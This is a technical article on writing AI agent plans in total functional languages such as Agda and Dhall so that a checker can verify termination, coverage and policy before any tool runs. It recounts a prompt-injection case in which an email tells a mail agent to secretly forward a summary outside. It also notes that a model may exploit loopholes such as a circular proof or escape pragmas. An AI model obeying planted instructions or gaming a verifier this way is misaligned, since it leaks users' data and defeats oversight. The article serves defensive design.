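# Total functional programming languages as formats for AI agent plans

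## What makes a programming language total, and why it matters for a plan

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions outside the model that query a database, send mail or call another model. Usually the model requests one tool call at a time and uses each result to choose the next, so the full sequence of calls is not known until the run ends. Alternatively, the agent can first write the whole course of action as a short program, called a plan, and a checker can examine it before any tool runs.

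The language a plan is written in affects what a checker can establish about the plan, and total functional languages are one family of candidates. A functional language builds programs from mathematical functions, which take an input, return a result and do nothing else. A total functional language accepts a definition only if its compiler can show that the function returns a result for every input. Dhall, a language for configuration files, is one example. Agda, Idris and Lean, which people use to write mathematical proofs as well as programs, also belong to this family, though they have some ways to opt out of the requirement.

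### Checking a plan before it acts

*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) argues for checking a plan before running it, using the example of a mail agent. The agent has one tool that fetches the user's mail and another that sends messages, and the user asks for a summary of the inbox. One message contains an instruction to forward the summary to an outside address and not mention it. Because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, it follows the instruction. A monitor on the tool calls could block the forwarding, but only after the agent had fetched and processed the private mail.

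In Meijer's alternative, the model writes a structured workflow before any mail is fetched, so text in the inbox cannot add a step. A misleading tool description or a malicious user can still distort the workflow, so a verifier allows it to run only if it complies with a written policy. The policy might, for instance, forbid data from flowing from the mail-fetching tool into the body of a message to an outside address. Java and .NET similarly verify a program's types and memory safety before running it.

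If the verifier accepts a plan, we know only that the plan satisfies the stated policy. Meijer gives the example of a user who wants to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and a model that writes a workflow to delete every text file. That workflow meets the requirement that the two files be gone, so the verifier rejects it only if someone adds a condition that all other files stay in place. Meijer also leaves some checks for run time. He acknowledges that nobody had formally measured how writing whole workflows affects an agent's success at its tasks, though he expects a gain.

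His policies concern what a workflow touches, not whether it finishes. His format doesn't guarantee that it finishes either, because each step names the next one, and a step that named an earlier one would create a loop.

A small office task shows how the question arises. The invoice plan fetches the invoices, sends a reminder for each overdue one and returns the count:

```
invoices = fetch_invoices()
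count = 0
for each invoice in invoices:
    if invoice is overdue:
        send_reminder(invoice)
        count = count + 1
return count
```

Many servers do not return everything at once. They return one page of invoices together with a marker for the next page, if there is a next page. The paged variant of the plan follows the markers:

```
count = 0
marker = START
repeat:
    page = fetch_page(marker)
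    for each invoice in page.invoices:
        if invoice is overdue:
            send_reminder(invoice)
            count = count + 1
    if page.next is NONE: return count
    marker = page.next
```

The daily variant has no return at all:

```
repeat forever:
    run the invoice plan
    wait until tomorrow
```

The plain plan ends because a list has finitely many entries. The paged plan ends only if the server eventually returns a page without a marker, and the text of the plan doesn't guarantee that. A faulty server that returned the same marker every time would keep the plan fetching pages and sending reminders to the same customers. The daily plan is meant to run indefinitely.

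### Two ways for a function to fail

A total function returns a result for every input of its type. A partial function returns no result for at least one input, either because none is defined or because the computation never stops.

Suppose the billing system marks each invoice as paid, open or disputed, but the plan's test for "overdue" handles only paid and open invoices. The first disputed invoice crashes the plan, perhaps after it has sent forty reminders. Compilers can find such gaps with a coverage check, which compares the cases in a definition with the possible forms of the input. The usual example of such a gap in functional programming is the function that returns the first element of a list, since an empty list has none.

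The other failure is a computation such as the paged plan on the faulty server, which crashes nowhere and goes on without end.

*Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) distinguishes total languages from ordinary ones by what an expression's type guarantees. In an ordinary functional language such as Haskell, an expression of integer type yields an integer if its evaluation succeeds, but the evaluation may also crash or run forever. In the languages Turner proposed, which he called strong or total, the evaluation always succeeds and yields an integer. Theorists represent both kinds of failure with an extra value, written ⊥ and pronounced "bottom", which every type in an ordinary language contains in addition to its proper values. A total language has no ⊥, so its integer type contains only integers.

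### The halting problem

Termination is harder to check than coverage. In 1937 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Suppose there were such a procedure, halts(p, x), which always correctly determined whether program p stops on input x. Then one could write a program called contrary, which takes the text of a program p, computes halts(p, p), runs forever if the result is yes and stops if it is no. If contrary stops when run on its own text, halts must have returned no, which was wrong. If it runs forever, halts must have returned yes, which was also wrong, so no such procedure can exist.

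A termination checker that always gives an answer and accepts only programs that finish must reject some programs that do finish. If it accepted all of them, it would be the procedure that Turing ruled out.

Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2011) point out in *Proving Program Termination* that proving termination is not always impossible, and that Turing's result does not rule out a tool that may answer "unknown". Since a tool that always answered "unknown" would also meet that condition, a checker's usefulness depends on how many of the programs that people or agents actually write it can settle. Some very short programs are out of reach. One example starts with a positive whole number n, halves it if it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and repeats until the result is 1. The Collatz conjecture, which dates from the 1930s, is that this loop ends for every starting number, and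 a sound checker could accept the loop only with a proof of the conjecture.

### Turner's rules

Turner restricted the language so that a compiler can tell from the form of a definition that it will finish. He published three rules for this in 1995 and returned to them in 2004 in *Total Functional Programming*, which presents the discipline as a way to bring programming closer to mathematics.

*Total functional programming* (Seo, 2015) summarises Turner's 2004 rules, the first of which is that every case analysis must be complete. Turner's 1995 wording required all primitive operations to be total. Under either wording, somebody has to decide what happens for inputs such as a zero divisor or an empty list. Turner defines 0 / 0 as 0. He offers two ways to handle a request for the first element of an empty list. The function can return either an element or a value that means "there was none",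 or it can take an extra argument to return when the list is empty. Both make the author of a plan think about the empty list, but the division rule doesn't make the author think about a zero divisor, so a plan that calculated the average debt over no invoices would report 0 without any warning.

A further rule forbids a type to refer to itself on the left of a function arrow. The notation A -> B stands for the type of functions that take an A and return a B. Self-reference as such is harmless: a list is either empty or an element followed by a list. The forbidden kind looks like this, in a notation close to Haskell's:

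```
data Silly = Silly (Silly -> Nat)

bad : Silly -> Nat
bad (Silly f) = f (Silly f)

bad (Silly bad) = bad (Silly bad) = bad (Silly bad) = ...
```

A value of type Silly wraps a function from Silly to natural numbers. The function bad unwraps such a value and applies the inner function to that same value. It covers every case and does not call itself, yet evaluating the expression in the last line never produces a number. An agent's plan will rarely need such a type, but allowing even one would make non-terminating programs possible again.

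The remaining rule does most of the work. Each recursive call must go to a component of the argument, which makes the recursion structural. The counting part of the invoice plan obeys it:

```
countOverdue []           = 0
countOverdue (inv : rest) = (if overdue inv then 1 else 0) + countOverdue rest
```

Here `inv : rest` is a list whose first element is `inv` and whose remainder is `rest`. The function calls itself on `rest`, which is a smaller part of the list it received, so the recursion stops at the end of the list. The paged variant breaks the rule because its loop continues with `page.next`, which comes from the server and is not part of any data the plan already had.

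The rule also excludes some functions that clearly terminate. Quicksort picks one element of a list, splits the rest into smaller and larger elements, and recursively sorts the two new lists. These lists are always shorter than the original, but they are not components of it, so the definition breaks the rule. Turner replaces quicksort with treesort, which arranges the elements in a tree and then recurses down its branches, making exactly the same comparisons. Fast exponentiation, which halves the exponent at each step, satisfies the rule if it is rewritten to recurse on the list of the exponent's binary digits. Turner admitted that it was hard to find a natural form that satisfies the rule for Euclid's algorithm, which computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

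Turner estimated that around 80 per cent of ordinary algorithms already obey the rule, and he conjectured that with practice the rest could be made to obey it without running slower. The estimate is an impression from his own examples, which were mostly sorting and arithmetic and included no programs that wait on servers. He reported no count. His claim about which functions can still be written is better supported, because it rests on a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. In a language whose functions can take other functions as arguments, the rules allow every function that first-order arithmetic can prove total. These include functions of no practical use, such as Ackermann's, which even on quite small inputs would take longer than any computer will last, so the rules don't limit how long a plan may run.

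For recursions that don't follow the structure of their data, Turner used a technique he called a sledge-hammer. The programmer adds an extra argument, a natural number that starts at an upper bound on the number of steps and decreases by one with each call. This number is commonly called fuel. With a limit of 500 pages, for example, the paged plan passes the totality check. Its author must then decide what the plan returns if there is a page 501, because the number of reminders sent so far is not what the user asked for.

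A limit of this kind does not suit the daily variant, because it would make an endless plan stop on some arbitrary day. Turner added codata for such programs, which are types whose values may be infinite, with a separate rule that each step must produce a piece of output before the next begins.

### Why proof languages insist on totality

A plan that finishes is worth having for its own sake, but the designers of proof languages have a more pressing reason to demand it. Consider the definition

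```
loop n = 1 + loop n
```

for a function from integers to integers. In a functional language a definition is also an equation, and a reader may replace either side by the other. With 0 for n, the equation reads loop 0 = 1 + loop 0. Subtract loop 0 from both sides, and what remains is 0 = 1.

The subtraction is invalid because loop 0 has an integer type but its value is ⊥, and the law that anything minus itself is 0 does not hold for ⊥. Haskell programmers have to remember this exception whenever they reason about their code. A language for proofs cannot allow such an exception, because every statement follows from 0 = 1.

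In Agda, Idris and Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. A definition that refers only to itself, such as "p = p", can have any type its author declares, so without a termination checker this one line would prove any statement, including that a plan never sends mail to an outside address. Missing cases would cause the same problem, because the first element of an empty list of proofs would count as a proof. Meijer warns that a model under pressure may exploit a loophole instead of solving the problem, and a one-line circular proof would be such a loophole.

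The type checker also has to terminate. To check whether two types match, a checker for one of these languages evaluates the programs in them to normal form, where no computation steps remain. In *Interactive Programs in Dependent Type Theory* (2000), Hancock and Setzer gave an example of a repeat construct that unrolls forever and showed that no algorithm can type-check a language that includes it.

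Lean allows general recursion without admitting 0 = 1. According to Lean's reference manual, a programmer may mark a function as `partial`, and the kernel, which checks proofs, then treats the function as an opaque constant and never unfolds it. Compiled code can run `loop`, but a proof can't use the equation `loop 0 = 1 + loop 0`. The manual's only condition is that the function's return type has at least one value, which prevents programmers from using a partial function to prove a false statement.

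The same arithmetic shows that a total language cannot express its own interpreter, even though that interpreter always finishes. Suppose a language in which all programs finish contained its own interpreter, a function run such that run p x is the result of program p on input x. Then d p = 1 + run p p would also be a program in the language, with some text t. Applying d to its own text gives d t = 1 + run t t = 1 + d t, which again implies 0 = 1. Turner states this result as a corollary of the halting theorem. He saw a choice between security and universality and thought that programmers could live with security. A stronger total language can contain the interpreter of a weaker one, and a compiler for a total language can be written in the language itself. This limit matters little for plans. Sending reminders does not require an interpreter, and an agent that wants one plan to start another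 can have the first plan do so with a tool call.

### Describing actions and performing them

A function in the mathematical sense sends no mail, so a plan in a total language needs some other way to act. The solution is that the plan computes a description of actions, and a separate program carries them out. Hancock and Setzer gave this idea a precise form. They start from a set C of commands and, for each command c, a set R c of possible responses. A program with results in A is then a tree of two kinds of node:

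```
leaf : A -> IO A
do   : (c : C) -> (R c -> IO A) -> IO A
```

A leaf holds a finished result. A do node holds a command and a function that maps each possible response to the program that follows. In the invoice plan, the root is the command fetch_invoices, with one branch for each list the server might return. If the list contains Ash (overdue), Birch (paid) and Cole (overdue), the branch leads to the command to remind Ash, then to the command to remind Cole, then to a leaf holding 2. The branch for the empty list leads straight to a leaf holding 0.

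"Execution is an external operation", Hancock and Setzer write. The executing program evaluates the tree until its top node is known. If that node is a leaf, the program stops with the result. If it is a do node, the program performs the command in the real world, takes the branch that matches the response, and repeats the process from there. Type checking requires no interaction, so a checker can go through the entire plan without sending any messages. The Idris textbook from Manning also distinguishes evaluation from execution. Programs of type IO describe sequences of actions, and the runtime system executes them.

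With the plan in this form, it is clearer which rejections are the checker's fault. Hancock and Setzer's basic type is inductive, so every path through a tree reaches a leaf after finitely many commands. The plain invoice plan is such a tree, with infinitely many branches that all end but have no common limit on their length. In the paged plan, the response to fetch_page can always contain another marker, so one path never reaches a leaf. Even a better checker would reject the paged plan at this type, given how its text describes the server. Quicksort, by contrast, is rejected only because Turner's rule is narrow.

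Trees with endless paths are also allowed, but they have a different type. Hancock and Setzer built a second version of their system in which a program may issue infinitely many commands, but the computation between one command and the next is always finite. The daily plan is a program of this second kind.

McBride's *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* (2015) uses the same kind of tree to argue against the common view that a total language cannot express arbitrary computations. It represents a recursive call as a request, like a request to a server. The definition of a recursive function then becomes a total function that gives, for each argument, a finite tree of further calls, and a total language can describe the workings of any Turing machine this way. Separate interpreters perform the calls. One takes a supply of "petrol", uses a unit for each round of calls, and gives up when none is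 left. Another returns control at intervals, so that whoever runs the program can continue or stop. So a total language's acceptance of a plan does not by itself mean that the run will end. That depends on the type at which the checker accepted the plan, so anyone relying on the acceptance has to look at the type.

Even at the strictest type, the guarantee covers only the plan, not the tools it calls. Hancock and Setzer's tree has a branch for every possible response but none for a response that never arrives. Every guarantee that a plan will finish, or will keep going as it should, therefore depends on each tool call returning a value of the declared type. No checker can test this by reading the plan. If the mail server opens a connection and never replies, the invoice plan hangs, even though its path is provably finite. The usual remedy is to set a time limit in the program that performs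 the commands, so that a missing reply becomes an ordinary response. Hancock and Setzer mention a write command that can return either success or failure. Once failure is a possible response, the coverage check requires a branch for it, and whoever writes the invoice plan has to decide whether to count a reminder that timed out.

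## How Agda decides that a recursive plan will finish

According to the Agda 2.9.0 user manual (2026), every program of type T terminates with a value in T unless the programmer explicitly asks for an exception. Agda enforces this with three checks that correspond to Turner's rules. They cover missing cases, types that refer to themselves, and recursion. The recursion check accepts far more definitions than Turner's rule does.

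### Missing cases

The invoice plan needs a test for overdue invoices. Here is a first attempt in Agda, with the three kinds of invoice from the billing system:

```
data Status : Set where
  isPaid isOpen isDisputed : Status

overdue : Status → Bool → Bool
overdue isPaid late = false
overdue isOpen late = late
```

The `data` declaration introduces a type with three possible values. The function takes a status and a truth value, `late`, which is true if the due date has passed. Agda rejects the function because no line handles a disputed invoice. According to Agda's *Coverage Checking*, the compiler turns the definition into a tree of cases. Each inner node splits one argument into its possible forms, and each leaf should come from a line of the definition. The `isDisputed` branch has no such line.

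The author can repair this with a line that returns `false` for disputed invoices, but there is a lazier way:

```
overdue isPaid late = false
overdue _      late = late
```

The underscore matches anything, so Agda accepts the definition, and the plan sends reminders to customers who are disputing their bills. If someone later adds a fourth billing status to the type, this line will silently cover it too. Under Agda's `--exact-split` flag, authors should mark such catch-all lines explicitly. Someone reviewing plans written by a model could use the flag to find these lines.

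An argument's type can also remove a case. `Vec A n` is the type of lists with exactly n elements, and a function that returns the first element can take a `Vec A (suc m)`, where `suc m` is the number after m. An empty list has length 0, which doesn't come after any natural number, so Agda doesn't require a line for it. Turner's two solutions to the first-element problem both gave the function something to return for an empty list. With `Vec`, the caller must instead establish that the list isn't empty before calling the function. The number of invoices a plan will fetch isn't known in advance, so the plan must test the list first.

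### Types that refer to themselves

The plan itself can be a value of a type like Hancock and Setzer's tree, with the two tools built in:

```
record Invoice : Set where
  field
    status : Status
    late   : Bool
open Invoice

data Plan (A : Set) : Set where
  done   : A → Plan A
  fetch  : (List Invoice → Plan A) → Plan A
  remind : Invoice → Plan A → Plan A
```

Here `done` is a leaf, and `fetch` and `remind` are commands. `remind` returns nothing for the plan to branch on, so its node holds only the invoice and the rest of the plan.

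The definition of `Plan` refers to `Plan` itself, including inside a function type. Agda allows this because `Plan` appears there only as the function's result. Agda would reject a node of type `(Plan A → Nat) → Plan A`, which has the same shape as the `Silly` type from Turner's rules and would make the same endless computation possible.

The compiler also follows a type through other definitions. Agda's *Positivity Checking* gives the example of a type D whose values contain a vector of further D values. Agda analyses how the definition of vectors uses its argument before it accepts D. This analysis is conservative, so it can reject harmless types. When a user complained that Agda had rejected a type he thought harmless, Andreas Abel, one of Agda's developers, agreed with him in *not strictly positive?! I don't believe it!* (2010) and explained that the checker is only "a sound approximation"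 of the property it tests. He advised the user to switch off the check for that file.

### How the termination checker compares arguments

With the type in place, the recursive part of the invoice plan goes once through the list:

```
sendAll : Nat → List Invoice → Plan Nat
sendAll count []           = done count
sendAll count (inv ∷ rest) =
  if overdue (status inv) (late inv)
    then remind inv (sendAll (suc count) rest)
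    else sendAll count rest

invoicePlan : Plan Nat
invoicePlan = fetch (sendAll zero)
```

Agda's manual distinguishes two kinds of recursion on smaller data. In primitive recursion, the argument loses one constructor with each call, as `inv ∷ rest` loses its first element here. In structural recursion, each call can use any strict subexpression of the argument. The usual definition of the Fibonacci numbers is structural but not primitive, because for the input `suc (suc n)` it calls itself on both `suc n` and `n`.

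To decide whether a definition qualifies, the checker uses a method from two papers named in Agda's source documentation. Andreas Abel and Thorsten Altenkirch wrote *A Predicative Analysis of Structural Recursion*, and Chin Soon Lee, Neil Jones and Amir Ben-Amram wrote *The Size-Change Principle for Program Termination*.

The checker first collects every recursive call. It has to treat functions that call one another as a group. The manual for Arend, a proof language that uses the same technique, describes this as a graph with a vertex for each function and an edge for each call, which the checker divides into groups of functions that can reach one another.

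For each call, the checker then compares every argument of the call with every parameter of the calling function. It enters `<` if the argument is a strict part of the parameter, `=` if it is no larger, and `?` if it can't tell. The two calls in `sendAll` give these tables, with the arguments of the call on the left and the parameters of the caller along the top:

```
call after a reminder:          call without a reminder:

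            count  inv ∷ rest               count  inv ∷ rest
suc count     ?        ?        count         =        ?
rest          ?        <        rest          ?        <
```

Each table describes one call, so the checker composes tables to describe a chain of calls. If one call passes an argument smaller than its caller's parameter, and the next passes that argument on unchanged, the value is still smaller than it was at the start. The result along a route is unknown (`?`) if any comparison on the route is `?`. Otherwise, it is `<` if at least one comparison is `<`, and `=` if all of them are `=`. When several routes connect the same argument and parameter, the checker keeps the most informative result. This is matrix multiplication with a different arithmetic. The checker repeats it until no new tables appear, which must happen eventually because there are only finitely many tables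 with three kinds of entry.

Every table that leads from a function back to itself and stays the same when composed with itself must have a `<` on the diagonal, meaning that some argument is smaller than it was in the earlier call. Under Lee, Jones and Ben-Amram's principle, this condition guarantees that the function terminates, because any endless run of calls could be divided, from some point on, into groups that each compose to the same one of these tables. Some argument would then get smaller forever, which is impossible for a finite piece of data.

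In `sendAll`, the entry for the list is `<` in both tables and in every composition. The counter grows after each reminder, but Agda still accepts the plan because one decreasing argument is enough.

Abel and Altenkirch's test looks for something slightly different, namely an order of priority among the arguments. The argument with the highest priority must never grow, and whenever it stays the same, the next one must fall, or stay the same while the one after that falls, and so on. Agda's older source documentation describes such an order as a permutation of the argument positions. Composing the tables catches some functions that have no such order. This function merges two lists by taking elements from them alternately:

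```
interleave : {A : Set} → List A → List A → List A
interleave []       ys = ys
interleave (x ∷ xs) ys = x ∷ interleave ys xs
```

The lists swap positions on every call, so the table for a single call has `?` in both diagonal positions. After two calls each list is back in its original position and one element shorter, so the composed table has `<` in both. Agda therefore accepts the definition, and someone who writes a plan that alternates between two queues of work doesn't have to rewrite it.

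The three symbols lose some information, because a loss of two constructors and a loss of one both appear as `<`. The manual makes the point with a pair of functions that work like these:

```
dropTwo addOne : Nat → Nat

dropTwo (suc (suc k)) = addOne k
dropTwo _             = zero

addOne k = dropTwo (suc k)
```

The call from `dropTwo` to `addOne` takes off two, and the call back adds one, so every round trip loses one. To accept this pair, the checker has to count these changes. Documentation from an early Agda release explains that if the counts have no limit, there are infinitely many possible tables, and the termination checker might not terminate. Agda therefore limits how far it counts. Version 2.9.0 starts with a depth of 1 and goes up to 3 if the check fails, while earlier versions stopped at 1 by default. The manual says definitions that need a depth of 2 are rare and recommends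 rewriting them instead of raising the limit.

### Ackermann's function

Ackermann's function shows why an order of priority is useful:

```
ackermann : Nat → Nat → Nat
ackermann zero    b       = suc b
ackermann (suc a) zero    = ackermann a (suc zero)
ackermann (suc a) (suc b) = ackermann a (ackermann (suc a) b)
```

The last line contains two recursive calls, one inside the other. The outer call passes `a`, which is smaller than `suc a`, and the result of the inner call, whose size the checker doesn't know. The inner call passes `suc a` unchanged and `b`, which is smaller than `suc b`. The call in the middle line has the same table as the outer call, so the three calls leave two comparison records, which need only the diagonal entries here:

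```
                 first argument   second argument
outer call             <                 ?
inner call             =                 <
```

Neither argument gets smaller in both records, but the first never grows, and when it stays the same, the second gets smaller. The Agda Wiki defines this order for pairs: (x, y) comes before (x', y') if x < x', or if x ≤ x' and y < y'. Composing the two records in either order gives the outer record, and composing either one with itself leaves it unchanged. Both records have a `<` on the diagonal, so Agda accepts the function.

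### A function that halves its input

Suppose that one record in a batch of invoices is corrupt. A plan can look for it by testing half of the remaining records at a time. To report in advance how many rounds it will need, it calculates how often it can halve the size of the batch, rounding down, before nothing is left:

```
half : Nat → Nat
half zero          = zero
half (suc zero)    = zero
half (suc (suc n)) = suc (half n)

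rounds : Nat → Nat
rounds zero    = zero
rounds (suc n) = suc (rounds (half (suc n)))
```

`rounds` finishes for every input because half of a positive number, rounded down, is always smaller than the number. Agda accepts `half` but rejects `rounds`, because `rounds` calls itself on the result of another function and the checker compares expressions by their form. `n` appears inside `suc n`, but `half (suc n)` does not, so the only entry in the table is `?`. Increasing the depth doesn't help, because there is no constructor to count.

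According to the source documentation, a failed check returns the problematic chain of calls. For `rounds`, that chain is the single recursive call, so an agent that receives the error at least learns which call to repair.

### Proving that the argument falls

The repair is well-founded recursion, in which the author proves that the argument falls and gives the proof to the function as an extra argument. It takes several definitions. The first two are a way of stating that one number is smaller than another, and a type whose values are proofs that a number is "accessible":

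```
data _<_ (m : Nat) : Nat → Set where
  here  : m < suc m
  there : {n : Nat} → m < n → m < suc n

data Acc (n : Nat) : Set where
  acc : ({m : Nat} → m < n → Acc m) → Acc n
```

A proof of `m < n` counts the steps from m up to n. A proof of `Acc n` holds a function that takes any number m and a proof of `m < n`, and returns a proof of `Acc m`. The proof of `Acc m` holds the same kind of function for the numbers below m, and so on down to zero, where the chain ends because no number is smaller. `Acc` refers to itself only to the right of the inner arrow, so it passes the positivity check, as `Plan` did.

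Every natural number is accessible, and the proof is an ordinary structural recursion:

```
below : (n : Nat) {m : Nat} → m < n → Acc m
below (suc n) here      = acc (below n)
below (suc n) (there p) = below n p
```

None of this mentions halving yet. The next part does, and it is what the checker couldn't work out for itself:

```
both : {m n : Nat} → m < n → suc m < suc n
both here      = here
both (there p) = there (both p)

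halfLess : (n : Nat) → half (suc n) < suc n
halfLess zero          = here
halfLess (suc zero)    = here
halfLess (suc (suc n)) = both (there (halfLess n))
```

The type of `halfLess` is the claim that half of any positive number is smaller than the number. The lines below it are the proof, by cases that follow the cases of `half`. The helper `both` adds one to each side of an inequality. Agda can now accept the recursion:

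```
go : (n : Nat) → Acc n → Nat
go zero    _             = zero
go (suc n) (acc smaller) =
  suc (go (half (suc n)) (smaller (halfLess n)))

rounds : Nat → Nat
rounds n = go n (acc (below n))
```

The recursive call of `go` passes a number and a proof. The comparison for the number is still `?`. The proof is `smaller (halfLess n)`, and since `smaller` is a part of `acc smaller`, Agda counts the result of applying it as smaller than `acc smaller`. So the recursion is structural again, on the proof instead of the number.

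The original three-line `rounds` has grown to about twenty lines. An author would normally write only `halfLess` and `go`, because Agda's standard library contains `Acc` and a proof that every natural number is accessible. The proof for halving is easy. For a plan that repeatedly merges duplicate customer records until no duplicates are left, the author would have to define a measure, such as the number of records, and prove that every merge reduces it.

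Using fuel takes less work, and here a supply of n is always enough. But nothing in the program shows that the line for running out of fuel is unreachable, whereas the version with `halfLess` needs no such line. If the author had set the fuel too low, Agda would still accept the function, which would return a wrong number.

### Switching the checks off

The manual's exception for programs that the programmer "explicitly requested" takes the form of escape annotations. Agda calls them pragmas, and an author writes them between special comment marks in the source. Other features create the same opening without being annotations for a check:

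| In the source | Effect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `TERMINATING` | Skips the termination check and treats the function as terminating | `a = a` can have any type |
| `NON_TERMINATING` | Skips the termination check, but the function does not unfold during type checking | `a = a` can still have any type |
| `NON_COVERING` | Skips the coverage check for one definition | A proof with missing cases passes |
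| `NO_POSITIVITY_CHECK` | Skips the check on self-referring types | Endless programs without a recursive call |
| `POLARITY` | Declares how an undefined type uses its arguments | The same, if the declaration is wrong |
| `postulate` | Declares a value or a proof without defining it | The author can assume anything |
| `NO_UNIVERSE_CHECK` | Skips the check that keeps types from containing themselves as values | A paradox that proves everything |
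| `COMPILE` | Replaces a definition with foreign code in the compiled program | The program that runs differs from the one Agda checked |

`NON_TERMINATING` resembles Lean's `partial`, but it protects less, because Agda doesn't require the return type to have a value.

A postulate can look harmless and still be dangerous. An example in the Agda manual postulates a new kind of arrow, along with functions to wrap ordinary functions in it and unwrap them. Each of these is harmless on its own. A `POLARITY` pragma then wrongly declares that a type may refer to itself on the left of the new arrow. With three more short definitions, the example constructs a value of the empty type, which is Agda's equivalent of a proof that 0 = 1.

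The option `--safe` makes Agda reject every item in the table, file-wide options with similar effects, and `--allow-exec`, which permits system calls during type checking. With `--allow-exec`, a plan could run other programs while Agda was checking it, before anyone had accepted the plan. Authors can write `--safe` in the file or give it on the command line. For a plan from a language model, whoever runs the checker should set it on the command line, so that its use doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

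Safe mode also affects how a plan connects to its tools. In the manual's "Hello world" program, the function that prints a line is a postulate, and a `COMPILE` pragma links it to a Haskell function. A tool call to a mail server would need the same two features, and `--safe` forbids both. The `Plan` type avoids the problem because a plan of this type only describes its commands, so it can be a safe module. A separate module that isn't safe, the runner, performs the commands. A safe module may import only safe modules, so the plan can't import the runner, though the runner can import the plan.

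### Faults in the checks

Agda's guarantees also depend on the compiler being correct. The release notes for version 2.9.0, on Stackage's *Agda* page, list 21 closed "consistency issues", which are faults that threaten the soundness of Agda's proofs. All three checks had such faults. A function call could make the positivity checker give a wrong result, the coverage checker filled in missing lines wrongly in some modules, and the termination checker could count a decrease in a part of an argument that it should have ignored. Safe mode in version 2.8.0 also let some postulates through. Since version 2.5.2, named modules inside certain function definitions had made it possible to prove a false statement, and Agda now rejects those modules.

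A built-in Agda function that decodes floating-point numbers ran forever on 0.0, both in the type checker and in compiled programs, until version 2.9.0 fixed it. Before that version, a plan that decoded an amount of 0.0 could pass every check and still hang.

The notes also include errors in which the termination checker rejected programs it should have accepted. It rejected one program when a field took two or four trivial arguments but accepted it with none, one, three, five or six.

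Agda has not repaired all the soundness faults in sized types, an extension that records the depth of a piece of data in its type. With sized types, the type of `half` could state that the result is no deeper than the input, so `rounds` might not need a separate proof. Agda stopped allowing them in safe mode because of several known faults, and according to the manual for 2.9.0, they are still excluded because they lack checks against inconsistent uses. The release notes list only issues that the developers have closed, so other faults may remain. Most of the 21 faults involve features that an invoice plan does not need, so an organisation that accepts plans from a model could reduce the risk by limiting plans to a small part of the language.

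### What acceptance establishes about the invoice plan

Suppose Agda accepts `invoicePlan` in safe mode, and its checks work as intended. Then `overdue` gives an answer for each of the three statuses, whether or not the invoice is late. For every finite list of invoices, the plan issues finitely many commands and then returns a natural number. It can only issue commands to fetch invoices and send reminders, because `Plan` has no nodes for other commands. Agda would reject the paged variant at the same type, because the comparison for its next marker is `?`.

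Agda doesn't check whether the returned number is the number of reminders. A plan that consists of `done zero` has the same type, and it sends nothing. To establish more, the author has to state it. Two small functions can evaluate a plan against a given list without contacting a server:

```
result : {A : Set} → List Invoice → Plan A → A
result invs (done a)        = a
result invs (fetch next)    = result invs (next invs)
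result invs (remind i rest) = result invs rest

sent : {A : Set} → List Invoice → Plan A → Nat
sent invs (done a)        = zero
sent invs (fetch next)    = sent invs (next invs)
sent invs (remind i rest) = suc (sent invs rest)

countRight : (invs : List Invoice) →
             result invs invoicePlan ≡ sent invs invoicePlan
```

The type of `countRight` is the claim that, for every list, the result equals the number of reminders. The author must add the proof, which recurses over the list and uses a lemma for a counter that starts at a number other than zero. For the list with Ash, Birch and Cole, Agda can evaluate both sides to 2 during type checking.

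Even with this proof, the plan may still send the wrong reminders. `overdue` could return `true` for disputed invoices. The plan could also construct its own invoice and send a reminder for it, since `remind` accepts any value of type `Invoice`. If the server lists the same invoice twice, the customer receives two reminders, and the count is still right. Ruling out each of these errors requires a separate statement and proof, or a narrower type for `remind`.

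The remaining gaps are in the runner. It has to translate the server's reply into values of type `Invoice`, and because the translation is foreign code, the coverage check won't catch a fourth status from the billing system. The runner also has to carry out each command exactly once and stop waiting when a server doesn't reply.

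## The same plan written in Dhall

Dhall has no termination checker because it doesn't allow recursive definitions. In the talk *Dhall*, the language's creator, Gonzalez (2020), says the project began as an academic question about whether people would tolerate programmable configuration files if the language could not express every possible computation.

A Dhall program is a single expression. The interpreter checks its type, evaluates it to normal form and prints the result or exports it to a format such as JSON. Evaluation doesn't send mail, so a plan in Dhall has to describe actions for a separate runner to carry out, as with the `Plan` type in Agda.

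### Repetition without recursion

In most languages a function can use its own name in its definition. Dhall reads such a name differently:

```
let x = "ha"
let x = x ++ "ha"
in  x
```

The `x` on the right of the second line refers to the earlier `x`, so the result is "haha". Without the first line, the interpreter rejects the program because `x` isn't defined yet. The same rule stops a function from calling itself. Dhall's official tutorial shows that the interpreter also rejects recursion through two files that import each other.

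A function can also loop without using its own name if it receives itself as its argument. The expression (λx. x x)(λx. x x), where λx introduces a function of x, turns into itself at every evaluation step. Dhall requires a type for every function argument, and no choice of types makes this expression pass the type checker. Turner's `Silly` type would allow such a loop, but its definition refers to itself, and Dhall's type definitions cannot do that either. Winitzki (2025), in *Programming in System Fω using Dhall*, identifies Dhall's core as System Fω, a typed calculus in which every well-typed expression evaluates to a unique normal form.

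All repetition comes from two built-in functions and others derived from them:

```
Natural/fold 3 T f start         = f (f (f start))
List/fold A [a, b, c] T f start  = f a (f b (f c start))
```

`T` is the type of the result, and `A` is the type of the list's elements. Before the first round starts, the number or the list already determines how many rounds there will be, so Dhall has no equivalent of a "while" loop.

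The function that Agda rejected, which counts how often a batch of records can be halved, shows what this means in practice. The author picks a number of rounds that is certainly enough, such as the size of the batch, and keeps a record of the work so far:

```
let State = { left : Natural, rounds : Natural }

let halveOnce =
      λ(s : State) →
        if    Natural/isZero s.left
        then  s
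        else  { left = half s.left, rounds = s.rounds + 1 }

in  λ(n : Natural) →
      (Natural/fold n State halveOnce { left = n, rounds = 0 }).rounds
```

Here `half` is another fold. For 1,000 records, the answer, 10, is ready after ten rounds, and the other 990 don't change it. According to Dhall's changelog, since version 1.42.2 the Haskell implementation has stopped a `Natural/fold` early once its value stops changing. The plan's author doesn't need to prove that the argument decreases, but too few rounds would give a wrong result, as with too little fuel in Agda.

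### The invoice plan as a list of actions

In this version of the invoice plan, the invoices are already in the program:

```
let Status  = < Paid | Open | Disputed >
let Invoice = { customer : Text, status : Status, late : Bool }
let Action  = < Remind : Text | Report : Natural >

let overdue =
      λ(inv : Invoice) →
        merge { Paid = False, Open = inv.late, Disputed = False } inv.status

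let step =
      λ(inv : Invoice) →
      λ(rest : List Action) →
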